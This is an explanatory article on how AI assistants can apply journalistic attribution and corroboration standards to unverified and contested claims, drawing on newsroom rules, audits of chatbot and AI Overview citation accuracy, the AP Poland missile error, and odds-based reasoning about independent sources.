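# How AI systems should report unverified and contested claims, using journalistic verification standards

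## What unverified and contested claims are, and how AI assistants come to report them

AI assistants are systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in conversation. People ask them what happened in wars, elections and disasters, often before anyone has established the facts. Reporters have long worked in that situation, and newsrooms have written rules for it. Reporters should name whoever made a claim, look for independent confirmation, check the pictures, make uncertainty clear and correct mistakes. Whether AI assistants can follow the same rules depends partly on the kind of claim they are repeating, and newsroom terms such as "unconfirmed" and "disputed" tend not to distinguish between kinds.

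Here is an invented news agency report about an invented town:

> An explosion wrecked the market in Telmar on Tuesday morning and killed 31 people, the town's health office said. Witnesses blamed an air strike by the government's air force. The air force said none of its aircraft had flown that day.

Suppose that the agency's reporter reached the market within the hour, and that investigators returned to the question of blame three weeks later. The claims (statements about the world that could be true or false, whoever makes them) then stand like this:

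| Claim | Evidence in hand | Who contradicts it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion wrecked the market | The reporter's own footage | Nobody | Verified, uncontested |
| 31 people died | The health office's word | Nobody | Unverified, uncontested |
| The air force did it (Tuesday) | Witnesses' word | The air force | Unverified, contested |
| The air force did it (three weeks later) | Bomb fragments, flight records and dated video that agree | The air force | Verified, contested |

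An unverified claim is one that the person or system repeating it has not been able to confirm with evidence beyond the claim itself. If a doctor has counted the bodies in Telmar's morgue and a reporter has only the health office's statement, the toll is verified for the doctor but not for the reporter, even if both give the same number on the same afternoon. The American news agency Associated Press bases its attribution rule on this distinction. Its journalists must say in the text who supplied any disputable fact unless they "witnessed, gathered or confirmed" it themselves.

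A contested claim is one that identifiable parties or bodies of evidence contradict. One press officer's denial can make any claim contested, so readers can learn very little from the label alone about whose evidence is better.

Whether a claim is false depends on what happened, not on what anyone knows or disputes. Suppose burial records later show that 19 people died in Telmar and that the health office had entered some names twice. The toll of 31 was then already false on Tuesday, even though nobody contradicted it. "Unverified" therefore doesn't mean "false", and a reporter who uses it as a polite word for "false" is judging the toll without evidence.

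Careless wording most distorts the claims in the last row of the table, which evidence has established but a party still denies. One example is the cause of the crash of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. As Pendry recounts in *New Technology, War, and Human Rights Reporting*, a Dutch-led international police team announced in September 2016 that a Russian army unit had fired the missile from a Buk launcher, which had crossed from Russia into separatist-held territory and then gone back. Russian officials first blamed a Ukrainian Buk and later offered numerous other explanations, all of which the police team discounted. A writer who calls the cause of the crash "disputed" describes Moscow's position correctly but misleads readers about the evidence. However, no fixed amount of evidence makes a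 claim established, and two careful newsrooms may start stating the same claim as fact in their own voice on different days.

### Where the verification rules come from

In *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, an excerpt from their book *The Elements of Journalism*, the American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue that what they call the "discipline of verification" separates journalism from entertainment, propaganda, fiction and art. They also try to recover an older meaning of objectivity, in which "the method is objective, not the journalist." Those who first asked reporters to be objective wanted them to test information in a consistent and open way, so that their biases would do less harm.

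The impartial tone of news writing is only a device, and without verification it becomes what Kovach and Rosenstiel call "a veneer covering something hollow". A language model can write in that tone about anything, whatever evidence it has. Kovach and Rosenstiel also list five working principles: add nothing that was not there, never deceive the audience, be open about methods and motives, rely on your own original reporting, and exercise humility. An assistant answering a question about Telmar cannot follow the fourth, because it has no original reporting of its own.

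Kovach and Rosenstiel complain that journalists pass on the discipline of verification haphazardly. News agencies have gone furthest in writing it down, partly because they sell their reports to other organisations, which can repeat an agency's error many times over. Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, which date from 1941, commit Reuters to supplying reliable news to newspapers, broadcasters, other agencies, businesses and governments. In its statement of news values, the Associated Press (2006) asked newspapers and broadcasters that had used a mistaken report to use the correction too.

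Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to try to disprove a story as well as prove it and to be explicit about what they don't know, and says it is "better to be late than wrong". As an exception, Reuters may report a rumour before anyone has confirmed or disproved it if the rumour is moving a financial market very fast, because clients need to know why prices are changing. AFP (2018), the French agency, wants its reporters to press even respectable sources, for example by asking an aid worker where they learned a casualty toll. Asking the health office in Telmar the same question might have exposed the double counting on the first day.

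Public broadcasters answer to the public for what they air. The BBC put impartiality ahead of accuracy when it last revised its guidelines, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Ofcom, an outside regulator, also oversees the BBC's online material, and its *BBC Online Material Code* treats "due impartiality and due accuracy" under a single heading. Pairing the two is awkward in a case like MH17, where an accurate account will displease one of the parties.

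The open-source investigators came later and from outside the trade. They establish facts from material that anyone can find, such as videos, satellite images, maps and flight records. Eliot Higgins, the best known of them, began as an amateur commenting under news stories about the weapons in Libya's 2011 uprising. He worked from home in Leicester, spoke no Arabic and had never been to Syria. Pendry reports that at one point he was monitoring 700 YouTube channels, which together put out 100 to 300 new videos from Syria a day, and that he thought 0.1 per cent of the videos were of interest.

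Higgins's method proved useful in August 2013, after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Rebels and the Syrian military immediately blamed each other. Foreign news organisations had withdrawn their staff because of kidnappings, and the first evidence was about 70 videos posted by residents. Higgins and the weapons specialist Dan Kaszeta argued that the rocket design was unique to the Syrian army, and pointed to earlier videos of such rockets in use, including some of the army's own publicity. Human Rights Watch used their work in a report that blamed the government. United Nations inspectors, whose mandate barred them from naming a culprit, confirmed the direction the rockets had come from. Pendry is sympathetic to the group, having written an assessment for one of its later reports, but he chose this case because independent agencies later corroborated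 the findings.

Higgins founded Bellingcat in 2014. It publishes its investigations together with the steps behind them, trains journalists and human rights activists, and has a unit that works on getting such evidence into court. Geolocation, working out from visible landmarks where someone filmed a video, has since become "a staple of journalistic practice", according to Eurozine's *We aren't telling you what we think*. Bellingcat gives readers its material and reasoning, whereas a news agency that relies on unnamed officials gives them its word that it has checked. Higgins preferred online posts to interviews because other people could check them. An assistant that passes on a Bellingcat finding can point its user to the evidence and reasoning, but for an anonymously sourced agency report it can offer only the agency's reputation.

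### How many people get news from assistants

Few people rely on AI chatbots for news yet. The *Digital News Report* of the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

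The pattern is similar in the United States. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from late August 2026 in which 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and 65% said they never do. Of those who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* covers a 2025 Pew poll in which only 1% turned to a chatbot first for breaking news, compared with 28% who turned to a search engine.

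Search engines now show AI summaries to people who never asked an assistant anything. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Counting only people who choose to use chatbots therefore understates how many read AI-written accounts of events.

The Reuters Institute found that, across 45 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, and 33% ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. This last group is handing part of the verification to the chatbot. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% who do so from search. The gap is mostly because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so somewhat under half of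 those users click through regularly. These figures are self-reported, and people probably describe their habits favorably.

### How an assistant produces an answer about the news

Suppose that on Wednesday someone asks an assistant, "How many people did the air force kill in Telmar?" The answer depends on the model's training, whether the system searches the web, which pages it finds, and how it combines them. A source's name, a date or an expression of doubt can be lost at each of these points.

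Training happens months before the strike. A language model learns from an enormous body of text by adjusting billions of numbers to better predict what comes next. Most articles only make the model slightly more likely to produce some statements than others. It does not keep the articles on file with their bylines and dates. If a hundred websites copied a claim from one ministry, the model can end up stating that claim without attributing it to the ministry.

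The model's training text also ends at a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and contains nothing about later events. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former policy official at Twitter, described the consequences in *AI companies have a news problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2024). Hours after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024, ChatGPT called the shooting rumour and misinformation. After Joe Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race, it told her that he was still the Democratic nominee. The first mistake is worse, because ChatGPT had no evidence of the shooting and reported an unverified claim as false.

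The major assistants can now search the web, but the model, or a smaller program in front of it, first has to decide from the wording of the question whether to search. If it doesn't search, the user gets information from before the training cutoff, usually in the present tense and without a date. Google has taken part of the decision away from the model. According to the Reuters Institute, it switches off AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for certain queries about breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead. It leaves them on for more contextual questions about the same events. This is a sensible precaution against stale answers, but it does less for contested claims, since people argue about who bombed a market long after the bombing is no longer breaking news.

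When the assistant does search, it turns the question into a query and fetches pages, a step known as retrieval. The user's question about Telmar assumes the air force is guilty, and a query that copies its wording will favour pages that do the same. The top result may be another site's rewrite of the agency report that omits the health office. Many systems then pass the model only selected passages from each page, to save space. If the denial is in the sixth paragraph and the system selects the first two, the model never receives it. A page may also show when it was last edited but not when the toll was current, and a stored copy may predate a correction.

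In the last step, synthesis, the model writes a single text from whatever it has received. Suppose it has the agency's original report, a rewrite headlined "Air force strike kills 31", and a Wednesday update in which the health office lowers the toll to 27. A short, fluent answer would be "The air force killed 31 people in a strike on Telmar's market on Tuesday." Every part of that sentence comes from a source. But it leaves out the health office, the air force's denial and the newer figure, so a claim that was unverified and contested in the agency's report now reads as established. A link at the end helps only the users who open it, and it may lead to the rewrite rather than the original report.

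Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quoted in Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026), warn that answer interfaces risk "collapsing the work of careful provenance and verification into an unsourced assertion". Provenance is the record of where information came from and how it reached the reader. The researchers base their argument on how such interfaces work and give no error rate. However, when 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they found serious sourcing problems in a third of them. The Associated Press tells its staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". Its journalists can then call the health office in Telmar, but most people who ask an assistant the same question won't.

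## Attribution: saying who made a claim and how they know

The health office in Telmar told the agency's reporter that 31 people had died. If the reporter writes "31 people died", the agency is stating the toll in its own voice. If the reporter adds "the health office said", readers learn who made the claim, and a few more words could tell them how the office knows. Newsroom rules on attribution mostly cover when reporters must add these words.

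### When reporters must name a source

The Associated Press wants the source in the same sentence as the information, just before or just after it. If a later paragraph gives more details from the same source, the reporter has to name the source again unless it is perfectly clear from the context. The agency must also credit facts it takes from competitors, "whether the other organization is a newspaper, website, broadcaster or blog", according to the rule quoted in Poynter's *AP issues new crediting and attribution guidelines*.

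In an older edition of its handbook, archived in 2011, Reuters told reporters to source every statement unless it was an established fact, it was clearly in the public domain, or a Reuters journalist had been on the scene. Its example of public-domain information was court documents. If a lawsuit accuses a company of fraud, a reporter can say in their own voice that the suit makes the accusation, but the fraud itself is still the plaintiff's claim. When Reuters staff witnessed something contentious, Reuters wanted the story to name them. If a Reuters photographer watched police beat a student unconscious, the story should say so and name the photographer.

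Reuters reporters normally put the news first and the source second, but for an allegation they had to put the source first. The Reuters handbook's example of what not to write was "Roman Emperor Julius Caesar has committed genocide, Gallic leader Vercingetorix said." A reader who stops at the comma would take the accusation as fact. Reporters had to write instead that Vercingetorix accused Caesar of genocide, and to repeat the source for each contentious statement. Reuters also banned phrases such as "it was announced" and "it was learned", which sound like attribution but don't identify a source.

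The BBC's *News Online Guidance*, written in the 2000s, similarly let its website staff use a report from a single news agency only "with great care and with clear attribution".

Editors generally prefer the verb "said" because most of the alternatives imply a judgment about the claim. Reuters warns its journalists against "insists", which might suggest that they are taking sides, and "refute", which means to disprove. The same reasoning applies to "claimed" and "admitted". "The air force claimed that none of its aircraft had flown" hints that the reporter doesn't believe it. "The air force admitted that two of its aircraft had flown" treats the flights as a fact and implies that the air force had been hiding them. A reporter who has grounds for doubt can state them: "The air force said none of its aircraft had flown, but flight records show two over the town."

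Heavy attribution can make text hard to read. In a list of sourcing problems, Poynter (2003), an American journalism institute, noted that stories may be "well-sourced, but barely readable", and suggested footnotes or editors' notes as possible solutions. AI assistants have settled on something close to footnotes, with results discussed below.

### Anonymous sources

Newsrooms impose much stricter conditions when they withhold a source's name. The Associated Press accepts anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, it is vital to the report, and the source will not provide it on any other terms. The source must also be reliable and well placed, and the agency has tightened its wording on this point. In 2017 it required someone "in a position to have accurate information", but it now requires direct knowledge. A press officer who reads out a toll that hospital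 staff compiled would satisfy the old wording, but arguably not the new one.

A manager must approve the material before the reporter files it. Under the Associated Press's 2006 rules, the manager must also know who the source is, so at least two people can judge whether the source could know what they claim. Reuters likewise requires special authorisation for any story that rests on one anonymous source. Under the older handbook, the supervisor considered the track records of both the source and the reporter, and noted the approval on the outgoing copy for the editing desk to see.

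The older handbook also ranked unnamed sources. The strongest was an "authoritative" source, who exercises real power over the matter, followed by an "official" source, such as a company spokesperson, and then by "designated" sources, such as diplomats. A source's rank depends on the subject. In Reuters' example, a foreign minister is an authoritative source on foreign policy but not necessarily on finance.

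Readers can't see these checks, so they depend on how the reporter describes the source. The Associated Press offers "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions" as a model, and wants reporters to add the source's motive when relevant. Reuters rejected "informed sources" and "reliable sources", asking "Would we quote an uninformed or unreliable source?" It also told reporters never to write "sources" when they had only one. In a conflict, they could use unnamed people on one side for facts about the other side, but not for opinions about it. For example, Reuters could cite an unnamed rebel officer on which direction the aircraft over Telmar came from, but would have to name the officer to quote them calling the pilots murderers.

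An assistant has no access to the manager or the source, so it can easily distort these descriptions. If it shortens the Associated Press's model description to "officials", the user no longer learns that the source was in the room and is led to think there was more than one source.

### What an attributed statement tells the reader

The sentence "The health office said 31 people died" is true if the office said so, even if burial records later put the toll at 19. The reporter repeats the office's claim about the death toll but vouches only that the office made it.

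There is a good case that this is honest, because the reporter vouches only for what they have checked, and readers can see that the toll is only as reliable as the health office. What officials say about a strike is also news, even if they are lying. If the agency held back every figure until investigators finished, people in Telmar would rely on rumour for three weeks.

An accurately attributed claim can still mislead, because readers assume that a reporter who passes on a figure without comment has no particular reason to doubt it. If a reporter had counted 12 bodies at the morgue but wrote only "the health office said 31 people died", the sentence would be true but would mislead readers. A writer could also build a false account of a war from accurate quotations by choosing whom to quote.

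Defenders of attribution can reply that a name was never meant to be enough, and that reporters should also tell readers how the source could know (access) and what the source stands to gain (interest). The Online News Association's ethics guide *Sources* asks journalists to make clear, as far as possible, what motivations their sources may have. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025), which examined 557 sourced statements in 34 news articles, treats "source justification" as separate from the source's name and title. The term refers to the words that show why this person is worth hearing on this subject, for example that they saw the event happen.

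How far a statement should move a reader depends on how likely the source would be to make it if it were true, compared with if it were false. A source's interest and access both affect this comparison. Suppose an innocent air force would deny bombing Telmar 99% of the time and a guilty one 95% of the time. A reader who initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely should move only from 50% to 51% in favour of innocence after hearing a denial. On the same invented figures, a guilty air force would admit bombing the market 5% of the time and an innocent one would say it had done so 1% of the time, so an admission should move the reader from 50% to 83% in favour of guilt. Both statements come from the same named source, and a reader who didn't know the source's interest would have no reason to treat them so differently. Lack of access can also make a statement weak evidence, since someone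 who was nowhere near the market might say the same thing whatever had happened.

This reply works while the truth is unknown. Once the reporter knows the toll was 19, describing the health office's access and interest is no longer enough, and the reporter has to say that the figure was wrong. Reporters also have to look for interests on every side, since the witnesses who blamed the air force may support the rebels.

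### Quotation as protection

In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), based on watching newspaper staff at work, the American sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued that reporters follow procedures such as quoting sources partly to protect themselves from missed deadlines, libel suits and angry editors. The journalists she studied treated "X said A" as a fact even if A was false. Quoting other people let them appear to keep their own opinions out of a story, though they could choose to quote someone who shared those opinions. She called such procedures rituals because they were only loosely connected to the objectivity they were supposed to serve.

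The agencies' guidance partly supports her. Reuters acknowledged in the older handbook that a named source may be no more reliable than an unnamed one, but said that a named source "gives more protection if your story is challenged". The Associated Press went further in 2017, saying that a report full of verifiable facts from named, authoritative sources is "impossible to dispute". But Russian officials have spent years disputing the MH17 findings, which came from a named police team that showed its evidence.

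However, both agencies expect reporters to do more than attribute a claim. Reuters says it remains liable for accuracy even when a named source is responsible for the information, and it wants reporters to cross-check what sources tell them wherever possible. Tuchman's criticism applies best to reporters who stop once they have a quotation. Readers can't easily tell which reporters those are, because the published sentence looks the same whether or not the reporter checked the claim.

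An assistant that writes "according to reports" is passing on a claim that nobody has checked, from a source the user can't identify. Reuters told its journalists not to base a story on "reports" or "unconfirmed reports".

### Names, links and links that work

People say that an assistant "cites its sources" when it names a speaker in the sentence, when it puts a link beside the sentence, and when the linked page really supports the sentence. An answer can do any of the first two without the other, and a link can be present without supporting anything, as some possible answers about Telmar show:

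| Sentence in the answer | Link beside it | Does the sentence name the speaker? | Does the linked page support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The health office said 31 people died." | None | Yes | No page to check |
| "31 people died." | The agency's report | No | Only that the office said so |
| "The health office said 31 people died." | A travel guide to Telmar | Yes | No |
| "The health office said 31 people died." | The agency's report | Yes | Yes |

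The second answer is the most deceptive, because a user who sees the link may assume that the agency established the toll. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) puts these failures in separate categories: naming the wrong speaker, giving no source for a key claim, and linking to a page that doesn't contain the claim.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested whether cited pages support the summaries above Google's search results. The three researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending American searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google displayed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model then split the Overviews into 98,020 separate factual claims and compared each with the text of the pages that the Overview cited. It found that 11.0% of the claims, about one in nine, lacked proper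 support:

- 7.0% did not appear on any cited page.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One Overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, when the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit.
- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The labels look reliable, since two people who rechecked 100 of them ended up agreeing with 98. The larger problem is that the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the 11% rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers fetched them. So 11% is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate of how often an Overview goes beyond its sources.

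Google responded that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and combine the results of several searches, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. This doesn't explain much, because the researchers had already compared each claim with every page the Overview cited. If anything, that made the test lenient, since the typical Overview cited eight pages and a claim could pass if any of them supported it, even if the nearest link led to a different one. Better sources wouldn't necessarily help, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites had little to do with how faithfully an Overview represented them.

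The study also provides little evidence about disputed events, since just over half of the searches were about sport and fewer than 4% were about politics. More importantly, none of the labels marks a claim whose speaker has been left out. If an Overview turned "the health office said 31 people died" into "31 people died", the checking model could well have marked the claim as clearly supported. The rate of unsupported claims could therefore be low even if Overviews often present other people's claims as Google's own.

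### Finding the passage behind a summary

Intelligence and security analysts need working citations more than most readers do. For them, "nothing can be reported without knowing the source of the information" (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025, *Where did you get that?*). The report describes tests from 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, but the design of the tests is still instructive.

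They produced summaries in two ways. In one, the model read the documents and wrote a summary freely. In the other, which they called hybrid, an older program first copied out the most important sentences, and the model rewrote only those sentences as a readable paragraph. For each summary sentence, a separate program then searched for the three source sentences closest in meaning, and human judges decided whether those supported it.

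The hybrid summaries did better on all three collections of documents. The judges found full support for at least 74% of hybrid sentences on news agency stories and on reports about cyber attacks. The figure was only 58.9% on the third collection, made up of tweets, Reddit posts and news snippets about disasters, which is the closest of the three to what an assistant finds in the first hours after a strike.

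Part of the advantage may come from the set-up. In the test on news stories, the matching program had to search only the short extract behind each hybrid summary, and the judges often saw a large part of that extract. Still, a sentence that stays close to one passage is easier to trace than one that blends several. Users may like such sentences less, though. B and colleagues cite research by Worledge and colleagues, who compared systems ranging from search engines to language models that write freely. As the systems moved toward free writing, people found them up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and users took up to three times as long to check the citations.

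### Whether summaries keep the speaker

A sentence can be traced to a passage and still leave out who was speaking in that passage. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) looked at this more directly in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers, and asked questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers.

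The tools erred more often by overinterpreting the documents than by inventing names or numbers, which accounted for few of the errors. One common form of overinterpretation was what the researchers call "attribution drift". In one answer, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Another answer described something that "is seen as" a threat without identifying who saw it that way. Reuters banned this kind of phrase when it told reporters not to write "it was learned". Drift occurred both in tools that retrieve passages and in Gemini, which read all the documents at once.

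Hagar and colleagues described these cases but didn't count them. One author did all the labelling, and 40 answers on a single subject are too few for a reliable error rate. The tests date from July and August 2025, so they involve older models. The tests are good evidence that drift happens, but not of how often it happens now.

Assistants can also attribute a claim to the wrong source, which may be worse than naming none. In July 2026, NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.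 The false attribution made propaganda look like reporting from an established magazine, so a user who considered the source's access and interest would have been judging the wrong source.

An AI system can also make a false attribution by treating a source's silence as a denial. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes an answer in which Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, "according to" the broadcaster, he had not.

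*Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example in which omitting who made a claim changes who appears to be at fault. Several documents describe the recall of a contaminated medicine. In one, the company says that the impurity came from an outside solvent supplier. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration trace the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model that summarised the documents in the ordinary way wrote of "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and cited the first document. The cited page does contain that explanation, but the summary omits that it came from the company and leaves out the investigators' finding. It therefore presents as fact the account of the party with the most to gain from blaming a supplier.

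*Attributable by Construction* proposes a method that ties each claim to the exact words behind it, groups matching claims from different documents, and marks pairs that appear to contradict each other. In the recall example, it gave a 0.91 probability that the company's account contradicted the investigators'. It can't determine which account is right, because it compares documents only with one another. But a summary that includes both claims and says who made each one at least lets the reader see that the company blamed its supplier, while federal investigators blamed the company.

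## Corroboration: counting sources that are independent

If a report names the health office, readers know where Telmar's toll of 31 came from, but not whether it is right. To find out, a reporter needs corroboration, which is support from evidence that doesn't depend on the health office. Newsrooms often simplify this to the two-source rule, under which they hold a sensitive claim until a second source confirms it.

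The Associated Press requires more than one source for anonymous material unless an authoritative figure supplies information "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy", as quoted by The Post Millennial. The exception makes sense because people without access to an event can't easily supply details of it. For example, an official who reads out the names, ages and burial plots of 31 dead people has probably seen the records, while one who says "about thirty" died may be repeating a radio report. The reporter can also check each entry on the detailed list.

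### What makes sources independent

Two sources are independent if each has separate access to the event and neither has shaped what the other says. Separate publication isn't enough. Suppose the reporter in Telmar wants to check the death toll. A gravedigger who counted the burials has separate access to the deaths. The mayor, who got the figure from the health office by phone, does not, and neither does a newspaper in the capital that quotes the mayor. The reporter can find this out by asking each source how they know. A reader who has only the newspaper sees a health office, a mayor and a newspaper agreeing on 31, although the figure came from the health office alone.

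This is circular reporting, in which many reports seem to confirm each other but all go back to one source, so their number is no guide to whether the claim is true. Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, many outlets reported that the defenders of Snake Island had refused to surrender to a Russian warship and had all died. The story came from Ukrainian officials, and some of the soldiers turned out to be alive in captivity, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*.

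People with separate access can also agree for reasons other than the truth. Two witnesses in Telmar may have discussed the explosion before the reporter arrived, they may both support the rebels, or they may both have heard an aircraft and wrongly blamed it for a gas explosion. A reporter can reduce these risks by choosing sources that are likely to be wrong in different ways, such as a witness and a flight record.

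### The Associated Press and the missile in Poland

On 15 November 2022, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the border with Ukraine. Russia had fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine's energy system that day, so it was reasonable to suspect a Russian missile. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack on it could have drawn the alliance into the war.

At about 1.30 pm US Eastern time, the Associated Press (AP) reporter James LaPorta wrote in an internal message that a senior US intelligence official had told him Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. He said Ron Nixon, AP's vice president for news and investigations, had vetted the official. An editor on the European desk asked whether that was enough for an alert or whether they needed "confirmation from another source and/or Poland", according to messages quoted in Fox News' *Pentagon says Russia bears 'ultimate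 responsibility' for missile that hit Poland*. LaPorta replied that the decision was above his pay grade.

A second editor said she "would vote" for an alert. *The Danger of Taking Official Claims at Face Value* quotes a message in which she added, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this." The agency sent the alert shortly before 2 pm.

The alert attributed the claim to the official, and the agency noted that Poland's government hadn't confirmed it, but neither precaution did much good. The alert went to thousands of news outlets, and some repeated it, including Reuters, which cited the Associated Press. Minutes later, Fox News cited a "senior U.S. official" for a similar claim. Viewers couldn't tell whether this was a second official or the same one. Anonymous sources generally create this problem, because nobody outside the newsrooms can count them.

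CNN then reported that Poland had confirmed that the missile was Russian-made. Ukraine also uses Russian-made missiles, so the statement did little to show who had fired this one. It looked like corroboration because Poland had its own access to the site, but a second source has to support the same claim, and being Russian-made is different from being fired by Russia.

Shortly after midnight, the Associated Press warned newsrooms that a new assessment from three US officials contradicted its report. That afternoon it took the story down and published a correction saying Ukraine had most likely fired the missiles to defend against a Russian attack. Polish and European officials later said they believed there had been only one missile. The agency dismissed LaPorta.

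The requirement for a second source was the check that failed. An editor raised it within minutes, but her colleagues went ahead with the alert without one. The exception for detailed information from an authoritative figure can't easily excuse them, since the tip in LaPorta's message had almost no detail. The editor who approved the alert also wrongly believed that Nixon had vetted the tip. Even if he had vetted the official, that would have shown only that this person was generally worth hearing, not that the official knew, on the day of the blast, whose missile had landed in a Polish village.

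A second US official might not have prevented the mistake, because that official could have been reading the same early intelligence. The Polish government would have been a better second source. Hours later, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, was still saying that officials did not know for sure who had fired the missile, according to Fortune (2022). If a Polish official had said the same at 1.45 pm, the editors would have had a good reason to wait.

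Other evidence also didn't depend on any official's word. Before the alert went out, analysts had pointed out that the debris in photographs resembled an S-300, a Soviet-era air defence missile that Ukraine still uses (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). The photographs didn't settle the matter, but anyone at the agency could have looked at them.

If the three officials behind the midnight warning were all describing a single assessment, their accounts were good evidence that the assessment existed but much weaker evidence that it was right. In that case, the warning may not be much better supported than the alert, which had one official behind it, even though three officials sound much stronger than one.

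### How much a second source is worth

A little arithmetic shows why independence matters so much. The calculation is easiest in odds. If a claim has a 20% chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 4. A new report changes the odds like this:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if the claim is false)

This is the same comparison that made the air force's denial in Telmar nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that a certain kind of source would report a missile strike 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. The report is four times likelier if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 4. Starting from 20%, different kinds of further evidence then lead to very different places:

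| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One report and ten articles copying it | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One report and a partly dependent second report | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Two independent reports | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent reports | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Once the first report exists, the ten copies would appear whether or not the claim was true, so each multiplies the odds by 1. Someone who mistook them for ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 for each one and end up at about a million to one.

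The partly dependent report multiplies the odds by 1.5. That figure would fit an outlet that copies its rival half the time and does its own checking the other half. If its checks are as good as the first source's, it will publish 90% of the time when the claim is true (always when it copies and 80% of the time when it checks) and 60% of the time when the claim is false, a ratio of 1.5. An outlet that did some of its own reporting therefore deserves some weight, though much less than a reader unaware of the copying would give it.

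Even copying carries some information, because editors don't copy stories they find absurd, so a factor slightly above 1 would be more realistic for a careful outlet. But in the first minutes after an alert, an editor in London or Sydney usually has no access to the event and can judge only whether the claim is plausible and whether the agency is normally reliable, which readers could also judge. And when the agency is wrong, ten editors who trust it will all repeat the error.

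Reporters rarely know these ratios, and there's nothing special about having two sources. One source whose detailed account was 20 times likelier if the claim were true would raise 20% to 83%, slightly more than two ordinary independent sources would. This is a fair defence of the Associated Press's exception. More surprising claims also need more corroboration. After two ordinary sources, a claim that started at 20% still has one chance in five of being false, which is a poor basis for reporting that Russia has struck a NATO country.

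### Why searching the web tends to produce copies

An assistant that searches the web may get back ten pages that all come from one source, because many sites reprint or rewrite the same news agency report. A denial may appear only in a notice on one company's website.

Software can remove nearly identical pages, but it will miss a rewrite in fresh words. If the system then passes only selected passages to the model, it may leave out the line in which a newspaper credits the agency. The model then gets eight passages that make the same claim in different words, with no sign that they share an origin. Even ConflictScore, a measure of how answers handle conflicting evidence, counts documents rather than independent sources.

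Models also don't necessarily favour the pages that a careful editor would. Wan, Wallace and Klein (*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, 2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those models are old now, and the study tested which pages persuade models, not whether models count copies as separate sources. Still, if models judge pages mainly by relevance, a rewrite can be as convincing as the original report, or more so if its headline matches the user's question.

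A false story about Iran shows how copies of a claim can mislead both newspapers and chatbots. After Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, people on social media claimed that Chinese cargo planes had switched off their transponders, the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position, and flown secretly to Iran. Their evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking website Flightradar24 showing a plane icon above Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline owns a minority stake.

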